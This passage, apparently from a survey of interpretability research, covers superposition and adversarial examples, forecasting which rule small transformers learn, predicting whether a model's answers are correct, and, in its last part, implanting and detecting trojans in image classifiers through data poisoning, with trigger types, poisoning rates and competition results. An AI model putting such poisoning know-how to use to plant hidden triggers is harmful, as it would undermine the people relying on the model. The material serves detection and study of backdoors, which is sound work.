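The modular-addition network's weakness comes from an algorithm that depends on exact values. Superposition does not cause it, because the network stores its frequencies at right angles to each other. Superposition can therefore be at most one cause of adversarial examples.

A well-known rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. In a 2019 paper, Ilyas and others argued that images contain patterns that help predict the label, but that people don't notice and a small change can destroy. On this view, an adversarial example adds such a pattern for the wrong class. As their main evidence, they trained a network on attacked images, each labeled with the wrong class that the attack aimed for. The network still learned to classify normal images correctly, so the attacks must have added patterns that help predict those classes.

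Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition can explain this too, because an attack activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves. But they fitted this explanation to a known result, so the experiment does not favor either side.

The artificial tasks do separate the two explanations. In Stevinson and colleagues' classification task, the researchers chose the data, and each input is evidence for only one class, so there are no hidden patterns to exploit. If attacks simply added evidence for the wrong class, they would raise only that class's inputs. The successful attacks also changed the inputs of unrelated classes, as predicted from the overlaps.

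Stevinson and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between networks trained from different random starts. They found that transfer depended on how similarly the networks arranged their features. If the weakness lay in the data alone, an attack on one network should usually work on another trained on the same kind of data.

| How classes occur together in the data | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transfer |
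|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.23 | 18% |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 32% |
| In a fixed cycle | 0.88 | 94% |

The data still matters here, because classes that often occur together push different networks towards the same arrangement of features. So both explanations are consistent with attacks often transferring between real image classifiers.

For real images, the evidence is much less clear. Stevinson and colleagues froze a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and passed its output through an added layer of two to ten dimensions. Under a weak attack, the network kept 61.7 percent of its normal accuracy with two dimensions and 81.8 percent with ten. The training photos and the frozen network were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the added layer. But narrowing the layer also lowered normal accuracy from 81 to 54 percent. Under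 an attack five times as strong, even the ten-dimensional version kept only 10.5 percent of its normal accuracy, although its layer has room for every class, so much of the weakness must have a cause other than too few dimensions.

The ResNet-18 result is also open to both readings. Gorton and Lewis could think of no way for adversarial training to lower the autoencoder's error except by reducing superposition. But superposition may fall because adversarial training teaches the network to ignore fragile patterns, which leaves it fewer features to store. The reduction in superposition would then be a result of the greater robustness, not its cause.

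A more decisive test would extend Wilkinson and Anley's work on digits to photos. Researchers could use a real classifier's feature directions to choose several visible, unrelated things that together should trigger a class, and compare them with equally prominent things whose directions do not overlap with that class. If only the first set triggered the class, and it stopped doing so in a second network with the same training data but a different arrangement of features, fragile patterns in the data would be a poor explanation for the effect.

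## Forecasting which rule a model follows on unseen inputs

In most of the cases so far, researchers explained one network and then designed an input for it. They can also choose unfamiliar inputs first, look inside many networks, and forecast how each one will respond. Li and colleagues did this with small transformers that classify strings of parentheses, either by counting or by checking the nesting.

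### Two rules that agree on the training data

The counting rule needs only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the nesting rule also checks their order.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Training |
| ((() | Reject | Reject | Training |
|)( | Accept | Reject | Testing only |

The training set had 200,000 strings of up to 40 symbols. Half of the strings pass both rules and half fail both. The test set had 1,000 strings that pass only the counting rule. A network that accepts all of these is counting, and one that rejects them all is checking the nesting.

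The researchers trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small). For each of these 18 combinations, they used five random starts and three orders of the training data.

Grouping the networks by their answers to the test strings gives three clusters. Networks in the first accept nearly every string, as the counting rule does, and those in the second reject most strings, as the nesting rule does. In the third, the answer depends on the first symbol alone, and the networks accept the string if that symbol is an opening parenthesis. This cluster contains 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay.

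These 18 networks can't be using the first-symbol rule on ordinary strings, because that rule would accept half of the strings that fail both rules. Li and colleagues suspect the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had the same test score at some point during training.

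Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, only three rejected every one, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent. The three-layer networks varied greatly. These results are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that networks either follow a rule or don't.

### Heads that track the nesting

To forecast a network's rule, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on ordinary strings. The network gives its answer at a marker after the last symbol, so they measured a(j), the attention from this marker to the symbol at position j. With o(j) and c(j) as the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to that point, position j is a violation if

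o(j) < c(j)

A head tracks violations on a string if, for some threshold t, a(j) ≥ t at exactly the violations or at exactly the other positions. In `())(((`, for example, only the third symbol is a violation, so a head tracks it if that symbol gets more attention than each of the other five, or less than each of them. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

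Among the ordinary strings, only those that fail both rules can contain a violation, and a network can reject all of them by counting. A head that separates out the violations anyway therefore hints that the network has learned something about nesting.

There are two main types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last symbol of the string is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the symbols that are not violations. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81 percent had only the sign-matching type.

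### How well the heads forecast the rule

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings. But only 68 percent of the networks that did so had such a head. The others may check nesting differently, since a transformer can do it by attending almost equally to every symbol, much as the bracket circuit in the Python model relied on an average.

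Li and colleagues also compared several kinds of forecast on held-out networks. Each score below is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | Held-out networks, chosen at random | Networks with a held-out training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
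| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already tested similar networks could forecast a new one's behavior better from its training settings than by looking inside it. But when the researchers left out every network with a certain depth and weight decay, forecasts from the settings were hardly better than guessing, while the attention patterns still carried some information. The higher scores in the middle column are also partly due to the one-layer networks, which are easy cases.

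The general statistics included the share of attention on the last tenth of the string and the size of the largest attention weight. A program that combined these statistics, none of which refer to nesting, predicted at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. But the program had to learn from networks whose answers on the test strings were already known, while a person who finds a hierarchical head has some reason to expect the network to follow a nesting rule before any network is tested on those strings.

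Running a network on a handful of strings like `)(` would be easier than forecasting from its internals, and would show fairly directly which rule it follows. Such a forecast is useful mainly when nobody has thought of the inputs that would tell the rules apart.

### Forming questions

For a second test, Li and colleagues used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can produce this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

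The researchers looked for an attention head in the first three layers that puts more than 20 percent of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 percent of ordinary sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76 percent favored the main auxiliary on the unfamiliar sentences. Those networks made up 85 percent of all the networks that favored it. These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with the head favored the main auxiliary, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it.

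All 79 networks had the same architecture and training settings, so neither could have predicted this difference. On held-out networks, the head scored 0.76 and the general attention statistics scored 0.72.

The reasoning behind this forecast is weaker than it was for parentheses. In ordinary sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would meet the definition too. These sentences alone can't show which of the two a head detects.

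### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether the parenthesis networks use their hierarchical heads, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the test strings, as expected if these heads support the nesting rule, while networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. Sign-matching heads therefore indicate that a network follows the nesting rule, but they make it follow the rule less consistently. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller effects.

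The definition of a sign-matching head may explain why. Every test string ends with equal counts, so its last symbol is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends more to the symbols that obey the nesting rule than to those that break it, and equal attention restores some of the evidence from the symbols that break it. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings, but they don't decide between the two.

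The reversal also depends on how the researchers classify the heads. It appears when they use attention on the test strings. When they use attention on ordinary strings, as in the main forecasts, ablating the heads tends to make both types of network reject fewer test strings. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings switch to favoring violations on the test strings. So the heads used in the forecasts do not, on the whole, work against the rule, although some do on the unfamiliar test strings.

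The same ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on ordinary and test strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who ran the ablation only on ordinary strings would have concluded that the heads hardly matter.

### Does a good forecast need a cause?

An internal feature can predict a model's behavior on new inputs without helping to cause that behavior, contrary to what many researchers expect. Sign-matching heads are one example, though they do affect the output, in the opposite direction to the behavior they predict. The question-forming networks are a clearer example, because the presence of their heads predicted which rule a network followed, but ablating those heads changed the average result on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point.

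Li and colleagues compare their method to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. Red hair can help predict that response without causing it. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning they judge a scientific concept by whether it predicts well, not by whether it describes a real mechanism.

The researchers could link hierarchical heads to nesting only because they trained and tested many similar networks, though, and nobody has 270 versions of a large chatbot that differ only in their training settings and random starts. The researchers also call the reversal in the parenthesis networks a proof that such cases exist, not a general result.

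### Forecasting whether a model's answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that causes do matter. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and forecast which of its answers to unfamiliar inputs would be correct.

The methods start from an algorithm that the model is thought to use. In the PriceTag task, for example, the model says whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm compares the price with each bound and combines the results. To find where the model represents the result of a comparison, a program searches for a set of directions in the activations. Copying the values along these directions from one run into another should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

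The more successful method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows.

1. Run the model on the new input and record its activations along these directions.
2. Take k familiar inputs from a set on which the model's answers have already been checked.
3. Run the model on each of these inputs again, with the recorded values copied in.
4. Count how often the model gives the answer that the copied value implies.

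If y_i is the model's answer in run i and y*_i is the implied answer, the score is the share of runs in which they match:

(1/k) · Σ_i 1[y_i = y*_i]

In name-copying, the intermediate result is the position of the name that occurs only once. If this name comes second in the new sentence, copying the intermediate result from that sentence into "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". If copying it into many familiar sentences changes their answers as predicted, the new sentence has probably activated the usual mechanism, and the model's answer to it is more likely to be right. Researchers can use this method without any examples of wrong answers.

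Value probing takes less work. It trains a probe on familiar inputs to decode the intermediate result, then uses the probe's confidence on the new input as the forecast. Confidence is low if the activations lie between two possible values or far from all of them.

Huang and colleagues tested name-copying, PriceTag, factual recall (RAVEL), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and instruction following (UnlearnHP). They changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency or the wording, and selected changes that made the model less accurate. The table gives results for one change per task, using the same kind of score as before, but for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. For confidence and non-causal probes, it shows the best version the researchers tried.

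| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Output confidence | Non-causal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Name-copying, different language | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

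Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of ten such tests and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Its advantage appears mostly on unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary PriceTag questions, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.96, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. When the currency format was changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.86.

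Some of this advantage comes from copying the values rather than from finding causal features. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the causal features, it did better than the last-token probe in the PriceTag, name-copying and RAVEL tests above, but about the same on MMLU and UnlearnHP. They also found features in early layers that strongly affect the answer but don't predict whether it is right. The model probably computes these features correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

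Counterfactual simulation also requires someone to propose an algorithm for the task, and each forecast takes many runs of the model. The researchers argue that a partial algorithm can be enough. For MMLU, they used only the multiple-choice format, because they did not know how the model answers questions about law or algebra.

Li and colleagues compare networks to ask which rule each one learned, while Huang and colleagues compare inputs to ask when a model's usual mechanism still works, so their results don't really conflict. A feature can reveal a network's rule without causing its answers, because the feature and the rule may both result from the same training history. That shared history doesn't help predict whether a model will answer a single input correctly, because the forecast has to use something that differs between right and wrong answers. The results suggest that a feature's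 causal role is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good forecast, but is a sensible guide to which features to try in a single model. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly, for instance by using counterfactual simulation on the parenthesis networks.

### Arithmetic in words

Output confidence did better in a later comparison. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on the same addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent in digits, 36.4 percent in English words, 17.9 percent in Spanish and 6.8 percent in Italian.

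They compared the neurons that each model uses for the different formats. For each problem x, such as 44 + 22, they made a version x′ with the sign flipped, 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each neuron i contributes to the model's preference M for its answer to x over its answer to x′:

(a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) · ∂M/∂a_i

Here a_i is the neuron's activation. The one percent of neurons with the highest average scores on problems written in digits make up the numeric circuit. If these neurons also have high scores on a problem written in words, the model is using much of the same circuit for it.

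De Varda and colleagues found that use of the numeric circuit correlated with correct answers, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. When a model hardly used the circuit, its answer was almost always wrong. When it did use the circuit, its answer was more likely to be right but could still be wrong, so circuit use predicts wrong answers better than right ones. To check this link, the researchers copied the circuit's activations from one run to another. The effect on the model's preference also predicted correct answers, and did so much better than the effect of copying random neurons.

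For Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares this forecast with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is just before it answers. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each accounted for.

| Language | Numeric circuit | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The circuit did at least as well as probes trained on 2,000 problems written in digits, and it provided some information beyond the entropy. But the entropy is the better single signal, and it is easier to measure. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit is a set of neurons, not an account of how the model adds. They can't explain why the forecast works or when it should fail.

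### Ranking image classifiers

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used circuits to rank whole networks by how well they cope with a new style of image. A classifier might learn from photos and cartoons, for example, and then have to recognize sketches. They extracted a circuit for each class in each style and compared the circuits as graphs. If S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another, and there are c classes, the network's score is

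(1/c) · Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) · Σ_(i≠j) S_ij

The score is high if a network uses similar circuits for the same class across styles but different circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on the new style was 0.88. Three standard measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. Banerjee and colleagues report that the score also beat methods that use images from the new style.

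The ranking provably becomes reliable as the number of sampled styles grows, assuming that networks with better aligned circuits also generalize better. That assumption was checked on the paper's benchmarks but not proved. The forecast can help someone choose between classifiers, but the overall score doesn't indicate which images the chosen one will get wrong.

### Predicting decisions from ten examples

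In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict a model's behavior when only a few examples of it are available. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the ten facts in the input. An AI agent saw the model's decisions on ten random inputs and had to predict those on 90 more. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool.

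Models can sometimes explain their own rules, so the researchers trained some to explain them correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. Asking the model worked at least as well as any tool when its explanations were correct. Gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when explanations were false or missing. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads predictions from intermediate layers gave no reliable benefit.

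The useful tools estimate which facts in the input would change the decision. They require access to the model's weights, but not an explanation of how the model decides. Someone without that access could get similar information by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the answer changes. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' benchmark could not do this because their ten inputs were chosen at random, so the results don't show how well a carefully planned behavioral test would work.

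### A competition on mathematical reasoning

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a new contest that applies the same question to much stronger models. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. Each entry in the new contest receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions.

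The changes include rewording the problem, renaming variables, adding typos or irrelevant information, and making the problem unsolvable. For each problem, mathematicians wrote a program that can generate variants and compute their answers. GPT-5.2 solved one geometry problem every time in its original form but only 60 percent of the time after rephrasing, though the organizers picked this as an example and it isn't an average.

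The plan was to use 180 problems, 30 of them in a private test set, and at least eight models. Entries run on the organizers' computers without internet access. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for methods that would need too much compute on larger ones.

In early trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last token of the problem was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasons was right 69 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Both figures varied considerably between subsets of the data, so the probe could still turn out to be more accurate than the classifier.

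Štefánik and colleagues planned to publish the final leaderboard on December 1, 2026, but no final results appear to be public as of December 5. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop for December 11. The rules allow entries to use token probabilities and other behavioral signals as well as activations, so a high score alone will not show that looking inside the model helped. Ranked teams must submit technical reports, which should make it possible to compare behavioral methods with those that use activations.

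## Finding implanted triggers in image classifiers

All of these forecasts start with an input and predict what the network will do with it. Finding the trigger of a trojan, or backdoor, is the opposite problem, because researchers know the strange response someone implanted and have to work out which input causes it. For example, an image classifier with a trojan might work normally on ordinary photos but classify any photo with a smiley sticker on it as a bullfrog.

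Trojans are a good test of interpretability tools because whoever implanted the trigger knows what the tool should find. Nobody has a complete list of a network's natural faults, so researchers can check the faults a tool finds but cannot count the ones it misses. Ordinary test photos also don't contain triggers such as smiley stickers, so measuring accuracy on them would not reveal the trojan.

### Poisoning the training data

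The usual way to implant a trojan is data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, by training it further on photos, some of them poisoned. They used three types of trigger.

- For patch triggers, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley or a clownfish, into one photo in 3,000 and changed the photo's label. They varied the patch's color and position and blurred its edges, so that the network could not simply learn to look for sharp edges.
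- For style triggers, they used a program to redraw one photo in 3,000 with a different texture, such as jelly beans or elephant skin, and changed its label.
- For natural-feature triggers, they changed only the label. An object detector picked out photos that already contained a fork, for instance, and the researchers relabeled about one photo in 1,500 as "cicada".

Half of the patch and style triggers work only on photos of one class. For example, the jelly-bean texture makes the network call a piggy bank a ruler, but it should not affect other photos. To teach the network this difference, the researchers also trained it on jelly-bean versions of other photos with their correct labels.

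The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The patch and style triggers made it misclassify at least 80 percent of photos, but the natural features were less reliable. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Stephen Casper explained that the object detector made mistakes and that objects such as forks appear in many shapes and positions.

### Saliency tools need the trigger in front of them

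Saliency tools mark the pixels of an image that matter most to the network's answer. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on photos that already contained a patch trigger. If a tool works, it should mark the patch. They scored each tool by the correlation between its map and the true position of the patch,

r = Σ_i (a_i − ā)(m_i − m̄) / √(Σ_i (a_i − ā)² · Σ_i (m_i − m̄)²)

Here a_i is the importance the tool gives to pixel i, m_i is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and ā and m̄ are the averages over all pixels. For comparison, they scored a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture and uses no information about the network.

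Only one of the 16 tools, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector across 100 photos and two networks. Five others did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, but not consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the network's output changes, so the most successful saliency tool doesn't look inside the network at all. It also has known weaknesses, such as missing very small or very large features.

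Even a perfect saliency tool would be of limited use for finding trojans. It explains a network's output on a particular image, so the user must already have an image containing the trigger. A person with several photos that the network misclassifies as bullfrogs could notice the smileys without the tool. On AXRP, Casper said that saliency tools might still help to establish responsibility after a known mistake, for example by checking whether a hiring system relied on an applicant's race.

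### Generating a picture of the trigger

Feature synthesis tools don't need a photo with the trigger. They generate pictures that cause a chosen response, in the hope that these will resemble the trigger. Several of them search for a patch p that makes the network choose the target class t, roughly by maximizing

average over photos x and positions l of log P(t | x with p at l) − λR(p)

P is the probability the network assigns to the target class, R is a penalty on unnatural patches, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

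Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools. One was TABOR, a method for recovering trojans, and another generated ordinary adversarial patches. Four were versions of feature visualization, which draws an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The seventh was Casper's earlier method of making patches with an image generator. They also added two methods of their own. One trains the generator to produce many different patches, and the other, SNAFUE, looks for natural pictures with similar effects.

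For each trojan, they made 100 pictures with each tool and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's objective. They showed these ten to people and asked which of eight options the pictures resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in color or meaning, such as a bowl when the trigger was a fork. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool's pictures, and another 100 judged the pictures from all nine tools together.

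The best score in the study was 49 percent, averaged over the 12 trojans, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. If everyone who did not recognize a trigger guessed at random, the share k who did recognize it would follow from

0.49 = k + (1 − k)/8

which gives k ≈ 0.42. But people probably don't guess at random when the pictures are unhelpful. TABOR's pictures looked like noise, and the researchers suspect that some participants chose the right answer because the noise happened to look more like it than like the other options.

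The four most successful tools were SNAFUE, the two based on an image generator, and one of the feature visualization methods. TABOR and the feature visualizations that encoded the image in a different way did worst. Combining all nine tools gave the best result, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools was generally successful with style triggers.

The researchers tested whether individual internal neurons would reveal the trigger. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, one at a time, and picked the ten that most raised the target class's score. Pictures of what activates these ten neurons were less helpful than pictures of what activates the target class's output neuron. The researchers think the network recognizes a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the chosen neurons also respond to unrelated things.

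SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that is among the images it searches. When the researchers added the four actual patches to its collection of natural pictures, its ten best suggestions included the correct patch in only two cases.

Some errors came from the participants rather than the tools. One set of pictures for the fork trigger showed something like spaghetti in front of gray stripes, and people tended to answer "bowl". Casper thought he would have recognized the stripes as the tines of a fork, because he knows striped patterns often activate a network's detectors strongly. He agreed that people trained to use these tools would probably do better. When he informally quizzed people on patch triggers, though, they usually got only about two out of four right.

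The researchers also gave the tools information that someone inspecting an unfamiliar network would not have. They started each search from the class that the trojan makes the network choose, and if a trigger worked on only one class of photo, they used photos of that class. Without this information, the inspector might have to repeat the search for all 1,000 classes.

### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to beat the 49 percent in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the four main entries.

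- Jieun Yun and others trained an image generator to make patches that fool the classifier, penalized patches that looked like the target class, and used differences between the trojaned network and a clean one to select the most useful patches.
- Hayden Moore and others built FEUD, which generates a patch, uses an AI model to describe it in words, and then has an image generator redraw it to look more natural.
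- Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. It translates each word into a direction v in the classifier's activations and measures how strongly that direction raises the score s of the target class, v · ∂s/∂h, where h is the activation vector. It then lists the words for which the trojaned network is most sensitive compared with a clean one.
- Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow generated whole images with very few assumptions about what they should look like, and encouraged variety among them.

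Yun's entry set a new record and FEUD came second, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives FEUD's score for each trigger. The table's fourth column shows how often the trigger fooled the network, and the last shows how many people recognized it from FEUD's pictures.

| Trigger | Type | Network's answer | Fooled the network | Recognized |
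|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | Patch | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 82% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Albatross | 93.3% | 92% |
| Green star | Patch | Orangutan | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Goose | 92.0% | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | 100% | 5% |
| Jelly beans | Style | Ruler | 96.0% | 27% |
| Wood grain | Style | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% | 5% |
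| Fork | Natural feature | Cicada | 30.8% | 85% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Bucket | 38.7% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Cellphone | 37.2% | 88% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 76% |

(The 2023 paper says that all but one of the natural features fooled the network on at least 40 percent of photos, which doesn't match these later figures.)

FEUD averages about 45 percent, so Yun's was the only entry to beat the old record. By trigger type, FEUD averages 59 percent for patches, 63 percent for natural features and, for styles, 12.5 percent, exactly what guessing would give.

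### Four secret triggers

The researchers had also implanted four natural-feature triggers that they kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find them and had one guess for each. This was harder than the survey in one way, because there were no options to choose from, but the entrants knew their tools well.

| Secret trigger | Network's answer | Fooled the network | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
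|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 | – |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Yun's team and Nicolson each found all four triggers. Moore's team found three, as did Tagade and Rumbelow, and Hieu Minh Nguyen, using SNAFUE, found only the spoon. Fifteen correct guesses out of 20 is a very good result, because the entrants had to name objects unrelated to the target class.

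Both entries that found all four triggers used a clean network for comparison. The comparison makes the task much easier because the clean and trojaned networks will have learned mostly the same things about drums, so the carrot should stand out. It would be less useful for finding a natural fault, since a clean network trained on the same photos would probably have it too.

### Why styles are so hard to find

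Strongly implanted triggers were not always easier to find. The style triggers caused misclassifications almost every time but were the hardest to recover, while four of the five entrants found the chair trigger, which worked on fewer than one photo in five.

One likely reason is that most of the tools draw a patch in one part of the image, while a style covers all of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Casper and colleagues adjusted TABOR to change the entire image for style triggers and it still failed. In their report on the competition, they leave open whether current tools cannot recover styles or survey participants cannot recognize them.

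Another difficulty affects every type of trigger. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that the easiest way to make a network output "dog" is to show it a dog, so a tool that searches for the strongest "dog" picture need not produce the trigger. Some of the results fit this well. FEUD described the jaguar style, which makes the network output a breed of dog, as a dog standing in grass, and elephant skin, which makes it output "ice cream", as a plate of food. The wrong guesses "barrel" for the drum and "boxing gloves" for the punching bag look like the same mistake. FEUD and Yun's method both penalize pictures that resemble the target class, but this evidently does not always prevent the problem.

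Natural features were harder to implant than patches, and some, such as the apple, were also hard to recognize. But FEUD did slightly better with natural features on average, perhaps because modern image generators are good at drawing everyday objects. Casper noted that a generator trained on ordinary photos produces clearer pictures but may be no better than those photos at revealing how the network responds to something unusual.

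Natural features are also the easiest triggers to find without any interpretability tool, because they occur in ordinary photos. The detector found a fork in about one training photo in 1,500. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, about 33 contain one, and the network should call about ten of those cicadas. Anyone who looked through the photos the network wrongly labeled "cicada" might well notice the forks. The researchers don't report comparing their tools with this simple check. It would not reveal the patches or styles, which do not occur in clean photos.

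### Are trojans too artificial?

Poisoning tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer, so a trojan may be much easier to find than a natural fault. Casper and colleagues accept this, and add that a tool could fail their benchmark and still be valuable, because the results come from only 12 trojans and may depend on the design of the survey. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes the benchmark as a basic sanity check. This is a reasonable defense when a tool fails, since a tool that misses a strongly implanted patch is unlikely to find subtler patches, but it is less helpful when a tool succeeds, because the tool may still miss natural faults.

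Casper's better reply is that the natural-feature triggers imitate a common fault. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet photos learns to associate forks with food and tennis balls with dogs, and relabeling fork photos as cicadas creates the same kind of association. The main difference is that "cicada" is an absurd label for a fork, which makes the trigger easier to recognize once someone has found it.

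A separate objection is that these tools only use the network's gradients or activations to search for an input, and none explains how the network gets from a fork to "cicada". Casper agreed that the benchmark covers only some kinds of interpretability, and said that reverse engineering a network would need other tests. He also thought that mechanistic methods might have an advantage with the most dangerous triggers, because a search can easily miss an input unlike any it has tried. In his view, researchers need a range of tools.

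There is little evidence so far that mechanistic methods have this advantage. Reese and colleagues describe using sparse autoencoders to search a language model for a feature representing a trojan, which was triggered by the word "playfully". The trigger changed which features were active, but so did "talkative", a control word with no implanted behavior. They could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan.

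### Detecting a trojan without finding the trigger

Sometimes it is enough to know that a network contains a trojan. For example, a company that downloads a trojaned classifier could discard it. Detection was the original aim of TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2020. Teams received clean and trojaned networks and had to tell them apart. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two main approaches.

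The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the network. One version applies to trojans that work on any photo. The network must assign the target class to almost any combination of features as long as the trigger is present, so the final layer tends to have unusually large positive weights for that class. To find it, one team added up the final-layer weights for each class and checked whether one sum was an outlier, using

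Q = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

For sums of 10, 11, 12 and 20, Q is 8/10, which suggests that the class with a sum of 20 might be a trojan's target. This method relies on an understanding of how a trojan affects a network, but it doesn't show whether the trigger is a smiley or a clownfish. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis works best when models are small and many clean and trojaned networks are available for comparison.

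The second approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger, much as feature synthesis tools do. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially for larger models. A reconstruction can show that something is wrong even if a person can't recognize the trigger in it. Reese and colleagues say that recovered triggers often have no identifiable features, which is why one of the program's teams developed FEUD.

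*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) reconstructs triggers using an image generator guided by the classifier. It reports up to 7.1 percent higher accuracy than other methods on a standard benchmark when the reconstructions are used to tell trojaned networks from clean ones. This figure does not measure whether people can recognize the trigger.

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues organized a 2022 competition with thousands of small image classifiers and described it in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). The competition is the clearest example of the gap between detecting a trojan and recovering its trigger.

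| Task | Best entry | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
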